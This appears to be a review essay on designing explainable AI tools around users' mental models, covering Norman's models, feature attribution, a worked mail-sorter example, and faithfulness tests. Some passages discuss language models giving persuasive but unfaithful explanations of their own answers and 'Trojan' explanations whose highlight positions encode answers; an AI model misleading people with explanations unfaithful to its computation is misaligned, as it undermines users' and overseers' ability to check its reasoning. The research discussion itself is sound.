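# Designing machine learning tools around users' mental models: the arguments and the evidence

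## What a mental model is and what explanation tools show

A mental model is a person's internal representation of how a system works or behaves. The person uses it to predict what the system will do and to decide how to respond. Psychologists introduced the idea to explain human reasoning, and designers of appliances and computers took it up in the 1980s. Researchers now apply it to users of machine learning systems, programs that derive their rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

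Wrong beliefs about such a system can cause harm even when the system works as designed. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2027) describes the case of a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits the files of a software project. Many projects contain a file named .gitignore, which lists files that version-control software should leave out, often including those that hold passwords and private keys. A programmer who believes the agent cannot read the listed files may send sensitive data to an outside company without noticing.

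Explainable AI research builds tools to help people understand machine learning systems. Most of these tools are designed around how the system works. *Uncommon ground* cites a survey by Adadi and Berrada in which all of the common methods deal with a system's internal mechanisms, and notes more recent calls to pay attention to the people who receive the explanations. Researchers disagree about whether designers should start from what those people believe, and the disagreement depends on what a few terms mean.

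### From Craik to Norman

The idea of a mental model goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, who argued in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that thinking predicts events in three steps. A person translates an outside process into words, numbers or other symbols, reasons from these to further symbols, and translates the result back into an expectation about the world. Craik compared this with Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of different frequencies to follow the height of the tide, though it looks nothing like the sea. A model in Craik's sense is anything that shares the "relation-structure" of the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment. Someone who carries a "small-scale model" of the world can test a bridge in thought before a train crosses it. But any such model is an analogy, and Craik thought that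 every analogy was bound to break down somewhere.

Four decades later, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird developed this into a theory of reasoning. Until then, according to *What are mental models?*, an online introduction to the theory, cognitive scientists had assumed that people reason by the laws of symbolic logic. Johnson-Laird (2010), in *Mental models and human reasoning*, argues that people picture possibilities instead. For example, the premises might be that either the market performs better or else I won't be able to retire, and that I will be able to retire. A reasoner forms one mental model for each possibility in the first premise, rules out the one that conflicts with the second, and concludes that the market performs better. The structure of each mental model corresponds to the structure of the situation, much as a floor plan corresponds to a building.

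People can hold only a few possibilities in mind at once. In one study that Johnson-Laird reports, about 75% of Princeton students' conclusions were accurate when the premises allowed two possibilities, but fewer than 30% were accurate when the premises allowed five. The most common conclusions fitted only one of the possibilities.

Johnson-Laird's mental models are often short-lived, built to solve a single problem. Designers use the term for a person's longer-lasting beliefs about a device, and researchers still disagree about where a mental model ends and a "folk theory" begins. The most influential account in design comes from the cognitive scientist Donald Norman. His *Cognitive Engineering* (1986) distinguishes the designer's conception of the system (the Design Model), the mental model the user forms (the User's Model), and everything about the system that the user meets, such as knobs,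 displays, error messages and manuals (the System Image). Users do not see the Design Model. They work out their mental model from the System Image, so a designer who wants them to understand the system has to get the System Image right.

The labels on Norman's refrigerator gave users a misleading mental model. It had two compartments and two controls, labelled "freezer" and "fresh food", which suggested that each control set the temperature of one compartment. But the controls interacted. Norman suspected that the refrigerator had only one cooling mechanism and one thermostat, so that one control set the thermostat and the other divided the cold air between the compartments. The instruction plate told owners to allow 24 hours after a change for the temperature to settle, and by then they could hardly remember what they had done.

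An explanation attached to a machine learning system is part of its System Image. The comparison with the refrigerator fails in one respect, because a refrigerator's engineers know how it works, while the training process sets a machine learning system's internal numbers. In *Tell Me More?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012) remark that even the people who design and build intelligent systems may have considerable difficulty understanding them, so the Design Model itself may be incomplete.

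Three years before the refrigerator example, Norman's *Some Observations on Mental Models* described the beliefs of people who solved arithmetic problems on pocket calculators while thinking aloud. They pressed the CLEAR key several times before each problem, even on machines that did not need clearing, and explained that a press sometimes fails to register. Most had used several calculators and mixed up their features. Their mental models were incomplete and unstable, but the habit was useful because one rule worked on every calculator and they did not have to remember the details of each. Norman concluded that a mental model is usually not technically accurate and only has to work for the person who holds it. He also cautioned that a researcher's description of a user's mental model is a model of a model, and may differ from what the user has in mind.

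### What people can know about a system, and about themselves

A functional mental model consists of beliefs about what a system does and how to use it. Someone who knows that the "save" button keeps a document, and that switching off the computer without saving loses the work, has a functional mental model of a word processor. A structural mental model consists of beliefs about how and why the system produces its results. An owner who knows that the refrigerator has a single thermostat and a divided stream of cold air has a structural model, and can work out why adjusting the freezer warmed the milk. Kulesza and colleagues argue that the difference matters most when something goes wrong, since knowing how to use a computer is little help when it will not switch on.

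They used the distinction in an experiment with AuPair, an internet radio station that picks songs to suit its listener. All participants took a 15-minute tutorial on operating the station, including how to steer it with descriptive words. One group then spent another 15 minutes learning how the station works internally. This group learned, for example, that the descriptive words come from sources such as music charts and Facebook pages, and how the program uses a measure of word importance to decide whether two artists are similar. The shorter lesson was meant to teach a functional mental model, and the longer one a structural mental model as well.

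Either kind may be right or wrong. A mental model is accurate to the degree that a person's beliefs match the system. Kulesza and colleagues call this "soundness", which can be confusing because the word is also used for a property of explanations.

A person who works with an AI system needs beliefs about the task and their own abilities as well as about the system. In *Development of Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration*, Holstein and Satzger (2025) distinguish beliefs about the task domain (what the data represent and which patterns are meaningful), beliefs about the AI system (which inputs it gives weight to and when its outputs are reliable) and beliefs about one's own strengths and weaknesses relative to the system. Norman had earlier observed the last kind in a calculator user who avoided the memory key because she expected to make a mistake with it.

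Holstein and Satzger give the example of an engineer who monitors a manufacturing process using a system that flags anomalies. When the system raises an alert, she understands that it has reacted to a sudden drop in temperature followed by a gradual rise. She knows the factory, so she recognises this as the effect of somebody opening the windows in winter, which does not affect product quality. She also believes she can judge such cases better than the system, so she dismisses the alert. An explanation of the system could have shown her the temperature pattern, but not that open windows had caused it. The example is invented, and the framework rests on existing psychological theory. Holstein and Satzger offer the framework as a set of propositions for later experiments to test.

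The engineer shows appropriate reliance, which means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. To do this, a person needs some idea of the system's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong.

### What explanation tools display

Common explanation tools describe the AI system, mostly its model internals. These are its weights (the numbers learned in training), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a particular input), and the features it responds to, along with how much each contributes to the output.

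A feature attribution scores how much each part of the input contributed to an output. LIME, a widely used method, makes many altered copies of an input, records the system's output for each, and fits a simple formula that approximates the system's behaviour near that input. SHAP takes the difference between an output and the system's average output and divides it among the features, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. For a refused loan, either method might show that a short credit history counted heavily against the applicant and a steady income counted slightly in their favour. Saliency maps, which are feature attributions for images, colour the pixels to which the output is most sensitive.

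Example-based explanations show cases instead of scores, such as similar earlier loan applications and their outcomes. Researchers also try to interpret a language model's activations, the numbers it computes at intermediate stages, by translating them into words or concepts. The logit lens is one technique for doing this. Activation patching swaps activations between two runs to test which ones affect the output.

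None of these displays reproduces the whole computation, so each leaves something out and may distort what it does show. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) described these two problems with terms borrowed from formal logic. Soundness is how far everything in an explanation is true of the system ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth").

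Designers can vary soundness and completeness separately, as Kulesza and colleagues did with a music recommender. The program found the fifteen listeners whose taste was closest to the user's and took artists from them. It then chose songs by combining the outputs of 100 decision trees, each a chain of simple tests on properties such as tempo and energy. One explanation, high in completeness and low in soundness, gave an overview of the whole process and listed all fifteen listeners, but replaced the 100 trees with a single test on one property, trained to imitate their combined output. Another, sound but incomplete, showed actual trees from the hundred but only five of the fifteen listeners and no overview.

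An explanation is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Faithfulness is closely related to soundness, but a plausible explanation need not be faithful. Suppose a system for reading chest X-rays has learned to rely on a mark in the corner of the film, because the portable machine used at the bedside of the sickest patients leaves one. A saliency map that highlighted the lungs would look right to a radiologist but misrepresent the system. A map that highlighted the corner would be faithful, but the radiologist might take it for a fault in the tool. Evaluating the maps only by whether doctors find them convincing would therefore favor the one that highlights the lungs.

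### Users and their requirements

An end-user requirement is something that a user needs to be able to do with a system. The main ones are:

- to predict what the system will do with new cases, and where it will err;
- to know when to rely on it;
- to correct it when its behaviour does not suit the user's purpose;
- to contest a decision that it made or influenced;
- to justify its use to others.

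Which of these matters depends on the user. A developer wants to find and fix faults, and has the access and training to examine weights and activations. A domain expert, such as the factory engineer, a doctor or a loan officer, has to decide case by case whether to accept an output. These experts seldom know much about machine learning, though they may know far more than the developer about the domain. A programmer who uses a coding agent is also in this second group, because they did not build the agent.

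Users, as well as developers, need to be able to correct a system. Kulesza and colleagues point out that a music recommender or mail filter keeps learning from its user after it is released, so when it then goes wrong, only the user can correct it.

People affected by a system's decisions did not choose the system and often never see it. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the American defence research agency DARPA, mention decisions on loans, hiring, insurance, prison sentences and release. They list four obstacles to explanation described by the computer scientist Ed Felten. The algorithm may be secret. It may be too complex for a layperson. It may use defensible information and still reach an unreasonable or discriminatory result. Or people may understand how it works and want to know how it can be justified legally or morally. The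 explanation tools described in the last section mainly address complexity. Someone refused a loan under an unfair rule gains little from an accurate explanation of the rule, unless it also gives them grounds for an appeal.

Auditors and regulators judge a system on behalf of others and care more about its behaviour over many cases than about any single output. Managers who answer to them are in a similar position. Mueller and colleagues describe executives who could once approve a simple statistical formula because it looked reasonable and fair, but who cannot defend a deep neural network to shareholders or regulators on those grounds.

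The groups also differ in what they already believe. *Beware the Rationalization Trap* argues that computational researchers, theorists and decision-makers each bring their own mental model of language to language models and need different explanations. Some users may not want explanations at all. In earlier work by Bunt and colleagues, cited by Kulesza and colleagues, people who had no direct control over a system's reasoning showed very little interest in any type of explanation.

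### Four views on where design should begin

Designers who accept all these definitions can still disagree about whether to start with what users believe or with what the system computes. In line with the first approach, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) argue in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that an explanation should anticipate misreadings, including false conclusions about matters it doesn't explicitly cover. Others would start with the system, because an explanation fitted to people's expectations may be plausible but unfaithful to what the system computes.

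*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) proposes AI agents that estimate a person's mental model of the agent's goals and capabilities, then either act as the person expects or give an explanation when one is needed. The remaining view is that designers should support the task instead of explaining the system, for instance by presenting the evidence for and against a decision and letting the person weigh it.

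## The case for designing from what users believe

The argument for starting from users' beliefs has five steps:

1. Users act on what they believe about a system.
2. A true explanation does not help users who misread it.
3. Misreadings follow patterns that designers do not foresee.
4. Researchers can find out what those patterns are.
5. Tools that designers build from this knowledge therefore serve users better.

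Each step has critics, and people who accept the conclusion disagree about how much designers must do to follow it. A small example shows how the steps fit together.

### A mail sorter that counts more than words

A mail program sorts messages about sport into a hockey folder and a baseball folder. It uses a simple statistical method called naive Bayes. For each folder, it multiplies the share of past messages in that folder by the probability of the new message's words among that folder's messages. The new message goes into the folder with the larger product. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a real sorter of this kind, EluciDebug, described in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015). The numbers in this example are invented and simpler than those in the real sorter.

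The hockey folder holds 30 messages and the baseball folder 10, so the sorter favours hockey by 3 to 1 before it reads a word. A message arrives whose words are twice as likely under baseball. The sorter multiplies the two ratios:

hockey : baseball = (3 × 1) : (1 × 2) = 3 : 2

It therefore classifies the message as hockey, with a probability of 60%. The user thinks that only the words matter, and the words alone favor baseball by 2 to 1, so they expect baseball and are surprised by the result.

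Suppose the program shows a word-weight display, a feature attribution that colours each word by the folder it favours and enlarges the words that count most. The display is accurate, but the words together favour baseball, as the user already thought, and the program has chosen a different folder. Because nothing on the screen points to the folders as the cause, the user may decide that the sorter is broken, or start adjusting the weights of words that aren't at fault.

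An explanation that supplies the missing belief could be short: "The words favour baseball by 2 to 1, but your hockey folder is three times as big, and the sorter counts that too. With equal folders it would have chosen baseball." It lists no individual words, but it improves the user's predictions. Someone who thinks only words matter will predict baseball whenever the words favour it. The sorter chooses baseball only when they favour it by more than 3 to 1, so this user is wrong about every message in between. The explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to add messages to the baseball folder. If the word probabilities stay the same, the sorter will file this message under baseball once that folder holds more than 15 messages.

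The explanation corrects a belief about the sorter, but it doesn't establish what the message is about. If the message is about baseball, the user was right and the sorter misclassified it.

A designer could have decided to show the folder sizes without knowing anything about this user. EluciDebug displays both words and folder sizes because Kulesza and colleagues wanted its explanations to be complete, which is feasible for a sorter that uses only those two kinds of information. They acknowledge that a complete explanation of a system with 10,000 features would overwhelm people. The designer of such a system has to leave most features out, and could keep the ones that influenced the output most. Those who would start from users' beliefs would keep whatever is missing from the user's understanding.

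### Beliefs and behaviour

Mistaken beliefs about a system can cause harm because they affect how people use it. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) gives a formal argument for this. After asking a language model a question and seeing the answer, a person revises their beliefs about which other questions it would get right. The paper calls the rule behind these revisions the human generalization function. People then use the model for the questions they expect it to answer correctly, so a model that is better on every question can make more errors in use.

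Suppose that half of people's questions are easy and half are hard. An older system gets all the easy ones right and all the hard ones wrong. People see it fail on a hard question, stop asking hard questions, and see no more errors. A newer system also gets half of the hard questions right. People who happen to see it answer one correctly start asking it all their hard questions, and a quarter of all the answers they receive are wrong.

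But users' beliefs about a system only partly determine how they act. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) draws on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who studied how people make sense of surprising events at work. It gives the example of a doctor whose software suggests a diagnosis and lists the symptoms that counted most. What the doctor does next may depend on whether they have just treated a similar patient, whether the rest of the care team agrees, and whether the nurses have noticed other symptoms in the visiting family. Kaur and colleagues conclude that better explanations alone will always fall short. They also recommend changes in procedure, such as asking each team member to review the diagnosis separately before anyone discusses it.

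A defender of the argument can reply that some of these influences are beliefs too, since Holstein and Satzger's wider notion of a mental model includes the task and the person's own abilities. But a doctor can't learn what the nurses noticed from an explanation of the software. The argument depends only on the more modest claim that false beliefs about a system are one cause of bad decisions. They are therefore worth correcting, though correcting them may not change what people do.

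### True explanations that users misread

Definitions of explainable AI often require that humans be able to understand an explanation, without specifying which humans. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2021) object to this omission in *A mental models approach for defining explainable artificial intelligence*. They treat an AI system as a member of a medical team, whose colleagues need to know how it reaches its conclusions, much as surgeons and nurses need to know one another's plans. In their definition, an explanation re-expresses the system in a medium that others can share. An explanation is accurate if someone could use it to reproduce the system's results, perhaps with some extra calculation. An accurate explanation is good if it also uses language its audience understands and helps them achieve their purpose. A system is explainable if a good explanation of it is possible.

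The same system can therefore be explainable to one audience and not to another. A statistician can understand a regression formula that adds up weighted factors to give a risk of heart disease, but a patient who wants to know what to change in their life can do little with it. New Zealand's handbook for family doctors presents such a formula as colour-coded charts, in which doctor and patient look up a band of risk by age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. The charts are less precise than the formula, but the risk bands they give are accurate. The mail sorter's word-weight display also contains nothing false, but nobody could work out from it why the sorter chose hockey, let alone with what probability.

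Perhaps users should learn to understand the explanation instead of designers changing it to suit them. Radiologists learn to read X-ray films, and nobody redraws the films for people who can't read them. Merry and colleagues mention a recommendation that physicians receive more training in statistics so that they can interpret a system's predictions.

Kawakami, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, agree that people often need time to learn, but they think this makes users' understanding more important to design. They point out that explanations are usually meant to inform people immediately and with little effort, whereas some kinds of understanding come only with practice and feedback. They propose treating the goals of explanation as learning goals and using a method from teaching called backward design. The designer first decides what learners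 should be able to do, then how to measure it, and finally what to show them. Researchers in explainable AI more often invent a technique and then look for uses for it.

Kawakami and colleagues discuss a tool that has helped staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screen reports of child maltreatment since 2016. The staff concentrate on whether a child is safe now, while the tool uses indirect signs of risk to predict outcomes much further ahead. The staff had had little chance to learn about the tool or how to combine its predictions with their own judgement. Kawakami and colleagues sketched two possible training exercises. In one, workers decide on real past cases with the tool's help and receive immediate feedback. In the other, they guess the tool's score and see how close they came. Kawakami and colleagues expected the project to reveal a need for different tools as well as better training.

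So trainers also have to find out what people get wrong. The objection still partly holds for people who use a tool every day. Some of their misreadings will disappear with practice, and a display built around a beginner's mistakes could get in an expert's way. Patients and occasional users will not get that practice.

### Patterns that designers miss

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications by philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists on how people explain things. Miller argues that most work on explainable AI relies instead on the researchers' own sense of what makes a good explanation. The people who understand a system best are poorly placed to judge whether an explanation would be useful to a layperson. Miller calls this "the inmates running the asylum", adapting a phrase from the software designer Alan Cooper.

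Four of Miller's findings apply to the mail sorter. People ask contrastive questions, meaning they want to know why one thing happened instead of another. The user asks "Why hockey and not baseball?", and the alternative they name is a clue to what they believe. People also expect an explanation to pick one or two causes from a possibly endless number. They find causes more satisfying than probabilities, so "your hockey folder is bigger" is a better explanation than "60% hockey". Finally, explanation is social. People fit what they say to what they think the listener already believes, so a friend who knew how the sorter worked would start by talking about the folders.

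These findings come mainly from studies of people explaining things to other people. Miller cites de Graaf and Malle's argument that the findings should extend to machines, because people attribute human traits to artificial agents and so will expect the kind of explanation they would get from a person.

Designers misjudge what users will understand. In *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach recall an experiment of their own in which, to their surprise, showing people a system's workings made them worse at noticing its large mistakes. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues found that a word's length affected how important readers thought it was to the system, even when the display stated the importance directly. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*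 (2023) reproduced this effect with different texts.

Because misreadings are so regular, designers can predict some of them from published research such as Miller's survey and the work on word length. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach argue that findings from social science are necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers must also use interviews, fieldwork and experiments to study the people who will use a particular tool. With the mail sorter, a designer could learn from a psychology textbook that users will ask why it did not choose baseball, but would have to study the users to learn that they have overlooked the size of their folders.

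### Finding out what users believe

Professionals who build machine learning systems already try to find out what others believe. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies, in fields including banking, healthcare and transport. The interviewees described interpretability as something like a negotiation between several people's mental models, whereas researchers usually describe it as a match between one person's mental model and one system. A data scientist in finance, for instance, begins a project by asking the client what they think drives the outcome and going through the available data with them variable by variable. Other interviewees spoke of a "curse of knowledge", meaning that builders find it hard to tell what their colleagues do not know.

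The interviews also revealed a difficulty that the word "misconception" can hide. When a system and a person disagree, someone has to decide which is wrong, and in practice the builder often relies on their own mental model to do so. The head of a consulting firm used the word "superstition" for clients' firm beliefs about their business, most of which turn out to be true and some of which are folk wisdom. The person is sometimes right, as in a story Wortman Vaughan and Wallach retell about a 1990s system that learned from hospital records that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The researchers found this odd, and eventually realised that hospitals sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where they did well. If the researchers had dismissed their surprise as a misconception, they would have kept a dangerous rule.

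Hong and colleagues recruited their interviewees, mostly data scientists, through acquaintances and referrals. Their study shows that practitioners think other people's mental models are worth investigating, but it doesn't show how often they understand those models correctly.

There is a logical reason to doubt that they can. *WatChat* (Chandra, Collins and colleagues, 2024), which presents a program that explains surprising behaviour in software, points out that any number of mistaken beliefs could account for the same surprise. For example, a programmer uses a command in Git, the version-control software, to remove a file from a project, then finds that they cannot open it. They may have believed that the command only takes the file off the project's list and leaves the copy on their disk, or they may have believed something else. When Chandra and colleagues asked 25 people to write explanations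 for puzzled colleagues, different people addressed different misconceptions in the same case.

They reply that most conceivable mistakes are ones nobody would make. An explainer can start with the most likely mistake and ask a question when two are equally likely. For example, the mail sorter's user might think that only words matter, or that the program looks only at the subject line. The explainer could find out which by asking, "Would you expect the same answer if the message had a different subject line?" Someone must first list the likely mistakes, and that list will be only as good as the methods for finding out what users believe. Norman's caution about a model of a model applies here too.

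### From known misreadings to better tools

Even if researchers can discover what users believe, designers may not need to know. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, who favour studying mental models, observe that more research has improved explanation tools through repeated design and testing than by examining mental models directly. They describe a team that asked data scientists what they needed, built an interactive display with them, and had them evaluate it. A team could improve the mail sorter in the same way without asking why any version worked.

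However, designers can only test versions that somebody has thought of. Repeated trials of different colours and sizes for the word weights would not have led anyone to the folders, but one conversation with a user might have. This is a good reason to treat users' beliefs as a source of ideas, but it does not establish that the resulting tools work better.

*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a proposal by the philosopher Andrés Páez that researchers should prioritize studying users' mental models over inventing new explanation methods. It also cites work that links better mental models to better performance by people and AI together. But according to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of an explanation depends largely on whether it lets people check that an output is correct.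 The mail user can check by reading the message, and can then move it to the right folder, whatever they believe about the sorter. Knowing about folder sizes matters more if they want to predict where the next hundred messages will go or stop the same mistake from recurring. Whether a better mental model is worth the effort therefore depends on what the user needs, and experiments have to measure how large the benefit is.

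### Three strengths of the conclusion

The least demanding version of the conclusion is that designers should test their tools against users' mental models. They may build an explanation however they like, provided they then check what people come to believe from it and what it enables them to do. In their agenda, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach ask for at least this much. They want designers to identify who needs to understand a system and why, take account of those people's mental models, and state in advance a hypothesis about what the explanation will enable them to do, which an experiment could disprove. For the mail sorter, a prediction test with messages whose words favour baseball by 2 to 1 would expose the failure of the word-weight display within minutes. This version hardly conflicts with designing from what the system computes, because a tool built that way can pass the test.

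In a stronger version, designers choose what to explain based on users' known misconceptions. The explanation about folder sizes does this, as does Chandra and colleagues' program, which picks out only the steps of a computation that the programmer's mistaken beliefs would affect. The explanation is still true of the system, and the user's beliefs affect only which facts it includes. The risk is that it leaves out something the user needs. Someone who hears only about folder sizes may conclude that words hardly matter, and a user with an unusual misconception may get an explanation that doesn't address it.

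The most demanding version of this argument is that explanations should describe the system in users' own concepts. Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that detects fake product reviews, in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*. They asked ten people to think aloud while judging real and fake reviews, and noted the cues these people relied on, such as details of personal experience, a coherent story, believable emotion and the reviewer's apparent motive. They then added these cues to the instructions for ChatGPT, which classified each review and justified its verdict using them. A typical justification would be that a review is probably fake because its language is inconsistent and the reviewer lacks credibility.

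The instructions are explicitly not meant to reproduce the logic by which the system reached its verdict. Naveed and colleagues defend this on the grounds that an explanation is an account people find adequate for their purposes, and that faithfulness is neither necessary nor sufficient for making sense of an output. Such an account would not meet Merry and colleagues' definition of a good explanation, which requires accuracy as well as suitable language. The evaluation cannot settle this disagreement, because it collected comparative ratings from 166 people without measuring their performance, and ChatGPT had classified every review correctly. Participants therefore never saw a fluent, familiar-sounding justification of a wrong verdict, which is where an unfaithful explanation would do the most harm. Kaur and colleagues argue that people who have a plausible explanation are not inclined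 to look for an accurate one.

An explanation can use people's own concepts and still be faithful to the system. The mail sorter could tell its user, "You get mostly hockey mail, so a message needs strong baseball words to be sorted as baseball," which is true and in everyday language. "This reads like a hockey message" is also in everyday language, but it fits the belief that only words matter and leaves a user who holds that belief as mistaken as before. Choosing between familiar concepts and faithfulness becomes hard when a system relies on patterns for which people have no concept.

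Designers can sometimes change the system instead, so that users' beliefs about it become true. A head of machine learning whom Hong and colleagues interviewed builds users' expectations into her systems as constraints. For example, she can guarantee that a higher grade average or law-school test score never counts against a candidate. Users who believe this have an accurate mental model on this point and need no explanation to correct it. But if the expectation does not fit the data, the constraint makes the system's predictions worse, and she said her team lacked good tools for finding out why.

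## The case for designing from what the model computes

Anyone who wants to correct a user's beliefs about a system has to know which ones are wrong. This was easy with the mail sorter because its designers wrote the rule that weighs folder sizes against words. A large neural network learns its rules in training, and researchers have to discover them afterwards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Advocates of starting from the system argue that this work has to come first, and that an explanation should report the findings whether or not they suit the audience.

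### Convincing explanations and faithful ones

The main worry is that an explanation shaped to fit what people already believe will convince them even when it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the system's actual reasoning. Because the judge's belief has legal consequences, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst possible outcome.

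Such explanations are easy to produce. A developer can train a second program to imitate the explanations people write, but nothing in that training makes its explanations match the computation they are supposed to describe. Language models now explain their own answers, and *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that their training favours convincing explanations over faithful ones. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) cites two recent studies in which people often found these explanations persuasive even when the answer was wrong.

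Tests with users may not reveal that an explanation misrepresents how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a display that claims to highlight the words responsible for each answer. It actually highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, so they make better decisions even though the highlights are unrelated to how the system reached its answers. Whether this matters depends on what the user needs. The highlights are enough for someone who only has to know when to rely on the system, though a confidence score would work as well without the false claims. But they would lead someone who wants to contest an answer to argue about the wrong words.

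Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, warned that user studies could push the field toward explanations that match users' expectations instead of what the model computes. People understand and trust explanations that fit what they expect. If their expectations are wrong, an explanation that repeats the error will at some point score higher in a study than a faithful one, and other researchers will copy it. For example, a mail user who thinks that only the words in a message matter might well prefer "This reads like a hockey message" to a faithful explanation that mentions folder sizes.

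### Testing an explanation against the system

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who understood the system well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test the explanation against the system instead. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues did this for saliency maps by replacing the weights of trained systems with random numbers. Some methods still produced much the same maps, so their maps could not explain what the systems had learned.

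Researchers have since moved towards tests that intervene on the computation itself. Barez and colleagues recommend two measures for any part of a network that supposedly produces a behaviour:

necessity = 1 − (score with the part disabled ÷ normal score)

sufficiency = score with only that part working ÷ normal score

Suppose a system normally answers 80% of questions correctly. With the part disabled it answers 20% correctly, and with everything else disabled it answers 72% correctly. The part's necessity is 0.75 and its sufficiency is 0.9, which is good evidence that the system relies mainly on that part to answer the questions.

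*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies the lesson of the random weights to tools that describe a language model's activations in sentences. A fluent description counts as an explanation only if some test could have refuted it. One such test is to alter the activations it describes and check whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly.

These tests all measure faithfulness indirectly and rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and systems. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that no explanation will pass every test, because an explanation simplifies and so must depart from the computation somewhere. They would therefore grade faithfulness by degree. This makes it harder to put truth first, because someone has to decide how faithful an explanation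 must be, and that depends on its purpose.

### How a faithful display can mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg soon found a weakness in their own standard. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) examined systems that classify texts in two stages. The first component selects some of the words, and the second receives only those words and gives the answer. Highlighting the selected words seems faithful by design, because no other word can reach the second component.

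But the first component reads the whole text and can classify it before selecting any words to pass on. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed that it is so short. The first component has learned that "Iran" tends to appear in negative reviews, so it classifies the review as negative, then passes on only the word "disappointed". The display accurately shows the one word that the second component received. A reader will conclude that the system misjudged "disappointed" and will not learn that "Iran" led to the classification.

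The pattern of the highlights can also encode the answer, for example if they fall near the start of a text for one answer and near the end for another. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation. To test whether this could happen, they trained another program to predict a system's answers from the positions of the highlights alone. On news stories with four possible topics, it was correct 35% to 42% of the time, depending on how the system was built, compared with 25% by chance. This does not prove that the systems used the positions, but nothing in their design prevented it.

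Many readers take a highlight as evidence for the system's answer, so Jacovi and Goldberg rearranged the system to make that true. It first classifies the whole text. A selector then looks for words that would produce the same answer on their own, and the program checks that they do. Many sets of words pass this test of faithfulness, however, and to choose the most useful one, the designer has to know what the reader is asking, such as why the system chose one topic and not another.

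Jacovi and Goldberg still reject plausibility as a goal. People ask for an explanation to understand a decision, not to be persuaded that it was correct. If they understand the steps, they can judge for themselves whether the steps are plausible.

### Concepts that people do not have

A designer who wants to describe a system in users' own concepts may find that none of them fits. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) starts from the premise that people and machines conceptualize the world differently. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised expert players with its 37th move in the second game against the champion Lee Sedol. If a general pattern lay behind the move, nobody has yet identified it.

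Familiar labels can hide differences between a model's concepts and human ones. Researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather give it a new name, as a reminder that the machine's concept only overlaps with the human one. They think researchers are biased towards finding human-like concepts in networks.

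*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) measures one such gap in 36 sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations down into many features, only a few of them active at a time. For each letter of the alphabet, it compares the closest feature in each autoencoder with the concept of text that begins with that letter. Only 5% of the 936 comparisons gave an approximate match. In 55%, the feature covered almost everything that began with the letter but was 2.7 times as broad, because it also responded when the letter came slightly later. A researcher who labelled such a feature "begins with b" would leave out most of what activates it, and the usual scores would not reveal the mistake.

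Researchers can also describe a feature without translating it into a human concept. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests recording which inputs activate the feature, which other features it resembles, and what changes when somebody strengthens or suppresses it. In a hypothetical case, one feature responds to certain mathematical proofs, musical passages and social interactions, and no short phrase describes what they have in common.

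Even this description has to suit a reader. A researcher could use a list of proofs and passages to design the next experiment, but someone refused a loan could do little with it. Hewitt and colleagues reject an exhaustive map of a network's parts as the goal, pointing out that biologists have mapped every connection in a small worm's nervous system and still do not meaningfully understand it. They also grant that ordinary words might describe any machine concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. They would instead coin words for machine concepts just beyond what people already understand. To do that, designers would have to know what people already understand.

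### Systems that might mislead their users

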